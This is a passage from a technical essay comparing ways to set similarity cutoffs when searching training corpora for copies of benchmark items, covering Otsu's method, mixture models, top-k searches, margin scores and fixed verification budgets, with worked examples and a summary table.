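Otsu's method doesn't detect them either. Separating the ten copies scores $10^{-8} \times 0.60^2 = 3.6 \times 10^{-9}$ on its criterion, while splitting the unrelated passages in half at 0.30 scores 0.004, over a million times as much. The method therefore sends half a billion passages to the verifier, and the cutoff would be the same if there were no copies.

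A mixture model has the same problem. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) notes that such a model always finds two clusters, even if the two files have no entities in common. Real similarity scores don't follow an exact bell curve. If there are a billion unrelated scores and ten copies, the model can improve its fit much more by using the second distribution to capture a slight skew in the unrelated scores than to capture the copies.

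Murray cites the statistician William Winkler's advice that matches should make up at least 5% of the pairs for EM estimates to be reliable. With ten copies, that means reducing the billion passages to at most 200. Murray tested filters on 10,000 artificial personal records, 1,000 of them altered duplicates, which made about 50 million pairs. Requiring the same initials left 371,944 pairs, and requiring agreement on at least two of five fields left 34,896. The share of matches rose from 0.002% to 0.3% and then to 2.9%, with no matches lost, and the estimated error rates became more accurate.

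In a benchmark search, this filter already needs a candidate cutoff. A mixture model may therefore help set the decision cutoff for a short list of candidates, but it can't set the candidate cutoff that produces the list.

Using only the best score for each item avoids some of this imbalance. If 100 of 1,000 benchmark items have a copy, contaminated items account for 10% of the best scores, even though copies are only a tiny fraction of all pairs. In *Unsupervised record matching with noisy and incomplete data*, van Gennip, Hunter and colleagues (2017) use a rule of this type to look for duplicates in police records, citations and restaurant listings. They take each record's highest similarity to any other record and set the cutoff at the mean of these scores plus one standard deviation. If that cutoff is at or above the highest of these scores, they use the mean instead.

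Suppose the cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean best score, so a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.03 give a cutoff of 0.71. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of items exceed the cutoff. The rule would flag the same share of a completely clean benchmark and of one in which every item has a copy, provided the scores are bell-shaped in both cases. It works better when contaminated items are a distinct minority. If 30% of items score 1 and the rest score 0.60, the cutoff is 0.90 and separates the two groups exactly.

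### A fixed number of results

A top-$k$ search sends the verifier the $k$ highest-scoring passages for each item, whatever their scores. The number of pairs to verify is therefore known in advance, e.g. 100,000 for 1,000 items with $k = 100$. For a clean item, this $k$ gives the same cutoff as a tail-based method that allows 100 chance matches, but doesn't require fitting a tail. For a contaminated item, copies take up some of the 100 places, and the search misses any copies ranked below the top 100.

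The right depth depends on the benchmark. For CodeForces, Spiesberger and colleagues raised the share of problems with a known duplicate from 28.4% to 75.9% by checking the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets instead of only the closest. For MBPP, checking only the closest match found a duplicate for about 90% of the problems, and the deeper search found one for all of them. Someone who chose $k = 1$ after a trial on MBPP would have missed duplicates for nearly half the CodeForces problems.

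Even the deeper search probably isn't deep enough, since Spiesberger and colleagues think more matches would very likely reveal more duplicates for CodeForces. These percentages also count problems with at least one duplicate, so finding *every* copy, which cleaning the corpus requires, may take a much larger $k$.

A rank cutoff returns candidates even when there are no copies to find. The researchers found no copies of MuSR's 250 murder mysteries, yet taking the top 100 matches for each mystery from each of the five datasets would produce 125,000 candidate pairs. A minimum score would prevent this, but the searcher would then have another fixed cutoff to set.

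A cutoff chosen from past searches may not suit new ones. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Adaptive Hybrid Retrieval Without Fixed Top-L Cutoffs*, studied searches that combine a ranking by meaning with a ranking by shared words. Most such systems read a fixed number of results from each ranking. A number selected using earlier queries did not transfer reliably across five test collections and five successive versions of a corpus. Zhang's method instead calculates how much the unread results could still contribute, and keeps reading only while they could change the final top results.

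A top-$k$ join uses similar reasoning to find the $k$ best pairs over the whole benchmark, rather than $k$ for each item:

1. Compare pairs until the list contains $k$ of them, and use the lowest score on the list as the cutoff.
2. Whenever a new pair scores above the cutoff, add it, remove the lowest pair and raise the cutoff to the new lowest score.
3. Stop when no remaining pair can score above the cutoff.

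If $k = 3$ and the first three pairs score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the cutoff starts at 0.5. If the next pair scores 0.9, the cutoff rises to 0.6. For Jaccard similarity, this tightens the length filter. A ten-word set could match sets of 5 to 20 words at a cutoff of 0.5, but only 6 to 16 words at 0.6. The join therefore speeds up as it finds better pairs, and with lossless filters it returns exactly the $k$ best pairs, apart from ties.

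A top-$k$ join is less suitable when copies are unevenly distributed. One popular question with 50,000 verbatim copies can fill the list and hide the contamination of every other item. If no copies exist, the join still returns the $k$ most similar unrelated pairs.

### Margin scores

A cosine of 0.80 is less impressive for a question that resembles thousands of pages than for one that resembles none. Researchers who search the web for translated sentences have the same difficulty. *WikiMatrix* (2019), which searched Wikipedia for translations in many languages, notes that a fixed cosine cutoff isn't consistent across the whole search. It uses a margin score instead, which compares a pair with its neighbours. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) defines the ratio version as

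$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\bar c_x + \bar c_y)},$$

where $\bar c_x$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours on the other side, and $\bar c_y$ is the same for $y$. In a benchmark search, $x$ would be an item, with passages as its neighbours, and $y$ would be a passage, with items as its neighbours.

A pair with a cosine of 0.80 has a margin of 1.6 if both averages are 0.50, but only 1.05 if both are 0.76. A single margin cutoff therefore adapts to each item and can return nothing when no passage stands out, though the searcher still has to choose its value.

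The method works poorly for items that have many copies. Suppose $k = 4$, copies have a cosine of 0.95 with the item, and other neighbours have a cosine of 0.50.

| Case | $\bar c_x$ | $\bar c_y$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, cosine 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.55 |
| Four or more copies, cosine 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| No copy, one similar question, cosine 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.33 |

The item with many copies has the lowest margin, below that of an unrelated but similar question. A cutoff of 1.3 would miss the most contaminated item and keep the false match.

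An early version of margin scoring was designed for a test collection in which each sentence had only one translation. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched billions of web sentences, warns that in a much larger corpus all $k$ neighbours may be valid translations, which makes the margin small. The original formula counts identical texts only once, but that doesn't help if the copies differ slightly. A benchmark searcher could instead average over results further down the ranking, such as 1,001 to 1,100, where copies are less likely.

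### Lowering the cutoff until matches appear

*SoftMatcha 2*, the search engine that finds phrases with similar words in the same order, has an adaptive cutoff. The user chooses $K$, the number of matching phrases to look for, and the program starts with a fairly high similarity cutoff. If it finds fewer than $K$ phrases, it lowers the cutoff and searches again until it has at least $K$ or the cutoff reaches a minimum.

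Yoneda and colleagues set $K$ to 20 and the minimum similarity to 0.45. For "olympics gold medalist", the 20th most similar phrase was "paralympics gold medalist", with a similarity of 0.66. For "importance of the machine learning", the 20th had a similarity of 0.56. The cutoff therefore adapted to the number of similar phrases in the corpus. Only 38 of 400 English queries produced fewer than 20 phrases above the minimum.

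Yoneda and colleagues chose the minimum partly so that about 90% of queries would return all 20. They also looked at phrases that fall below it, such as "natural language software", which has a similarity of 0.446 to "natural language processing" but means something different.

This procedure always finds the $K$ most similar phrases in the corpus by the program's own measure, or every phrase above the minimum if there are fewer than $K$. These phrases may not include every copy, or any copy at all. A common phrase may have 20 close variants that fill the list before a reworded copy appears. If an unusual question has no copy, the program fills the list with increasingly distant phrases. $K$ also counts distinct phrases rather than occurrences. One of the results for the Olympic query, "olympic gold medalist", occurs 95,816 times, so 20 phrases can produce a very large number of passages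 to verify.

Yoneda and colleagues used fixed cutoffs instead in their contamination test. Fixed cutoffs make more sense there because the evidence of contamination is the share of a question's ten-token runs that have a match. If the program lowered the cutoff until each run had matches, clean and contaminated questions would look much more alike.

### Spending a fixed budget

A searcher can also start from the number of pairs that the verifier can check. If the searcher can afford $B$ verifications, the candidate cutoff is the lowest score $t$ for which

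$$\sum_i N\, S_i(t) \le B,$$

where $N$ is the number of passages and $S_i(t)$ is the share that score above $t$ against item $i$. This is the lowest cutoff that the searcher can afford, so for a given filter it loses the fewest copies.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the searcher has 55 dollars, enough for a million judgements by Claude Haiku 5.5. To set the cutoff, the searcher runs the filter on a random 1% of the passages and takes the score that 10,000 pairs exceed, since 10,000 is 1% of the million. The searcher doesn't need a formula for the tail, because 10,000 pairs are plenty for an estimate. But if the corpus contains many duplicates, the number of candidates may differ noticeably from a million.

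In the tail example, where 100,000 of a billion passages score above 0.55 with $\sigma = 0.02$, a budget of 1,000 candidates per item gives a cutoff of 0.64. A budget ten times larger lowers the cutoff by 0.046. Each extra dollar therefore lowers it by less than the one before, but spending more may still be worthwhile if many paraphrases score just below the cutoff.

A searcher can divide the candidate budget by applying one cutoff to every item or by giving each item the same number of candidates. A common cutoff gives most of the candidates to items with ordinary wording. If one item has $\sigma = 0.02$ and another has $\sigma = 0.03$, a shared budget of 2,000 candidates gives a common cutoff of 0.67, and the second item gets almost nine-tenths of the candidates. Giving each item 1,000 candidates sets their cutoffs at 0.64 and 0.69. The equal division is safer if the searcher wants to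 know which items are contaminated, because every item gets a reasonably deep search.

Translation researchers have used a similar rule. *Unsupervised Bitext Mining and Translation via Self-trained Contextual Embeddings* (2020) describes setting the margin cutoff so that the search returns 2.5 million sentence pairs for each pair of languages. This makes the amount of data predictable, but its quality can still vary, because a language pair with only a million real translations would also get 2.5 million sentence pairs.

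A budget limits cost but doesn't control recall, so the searcher should keep some of it for a weighted sample of pairs below the cutoff. The results can also show whether the budget is reasonable. If one in 5,000 pairs just below the cutoff is a copy, each further copy costs about 28 cents to find, and a larger budget is probably worth it. If the copies stop well above the cutoff, the searcher can save money by raising the cutoff for similar corpora.

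### The rules compared

| Rule | What it assumes | What it costs | What it does when there is no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Copies score close together and well above other passages | Sorting one list per item | Returns at least one passage unless there is a minimum gap |
| Otsu's split | Two groups, neither of them tiny | One histogram | Splits the unrelated passages |
| Two-part mixture | Suitable curves, and copies making up about 5% of pairs or more | Repeated fitting on a filtered list | Fits a second group anyway |
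| Fellegi–Sunter | Accurate score distributions for copies and other pairs | Fitting, plus review of the middle zone | Sends the middle zone to review |
| Mean plus one standard deviation of best scores | Contaminated items are a distinct minority | One best score per item | Flags about 16% of items if the scores are bell-shaped |
| Top-$k$ per item | Every copy ranks among the first $k$ | $k$ verifications per item | Returns $k$ passages per item |
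| Top-$k$ join | Every copy is among the $k$ best pairs overall | An exact search and $k$ verifications | Returns $k$ pairs |
| Margin score | Few of an item's nearest neighbours are copies | Neighbour searches in both directions | Can return nothing |
| Lowering the cutoff until $K$ matches appear | Copies are among the $K$ most similar phrases | Repeated searches | Returns up to $K$ phrases above the minimum |
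| Tail of unrelated scores | The fitted tail holds at high scores | A background sample for each item | Returns about the chosen number of chance matches |
| Fixed budget | Copies score above the lowest affordable cutoff | The whole budget | Spends the budget on unrelated passages |
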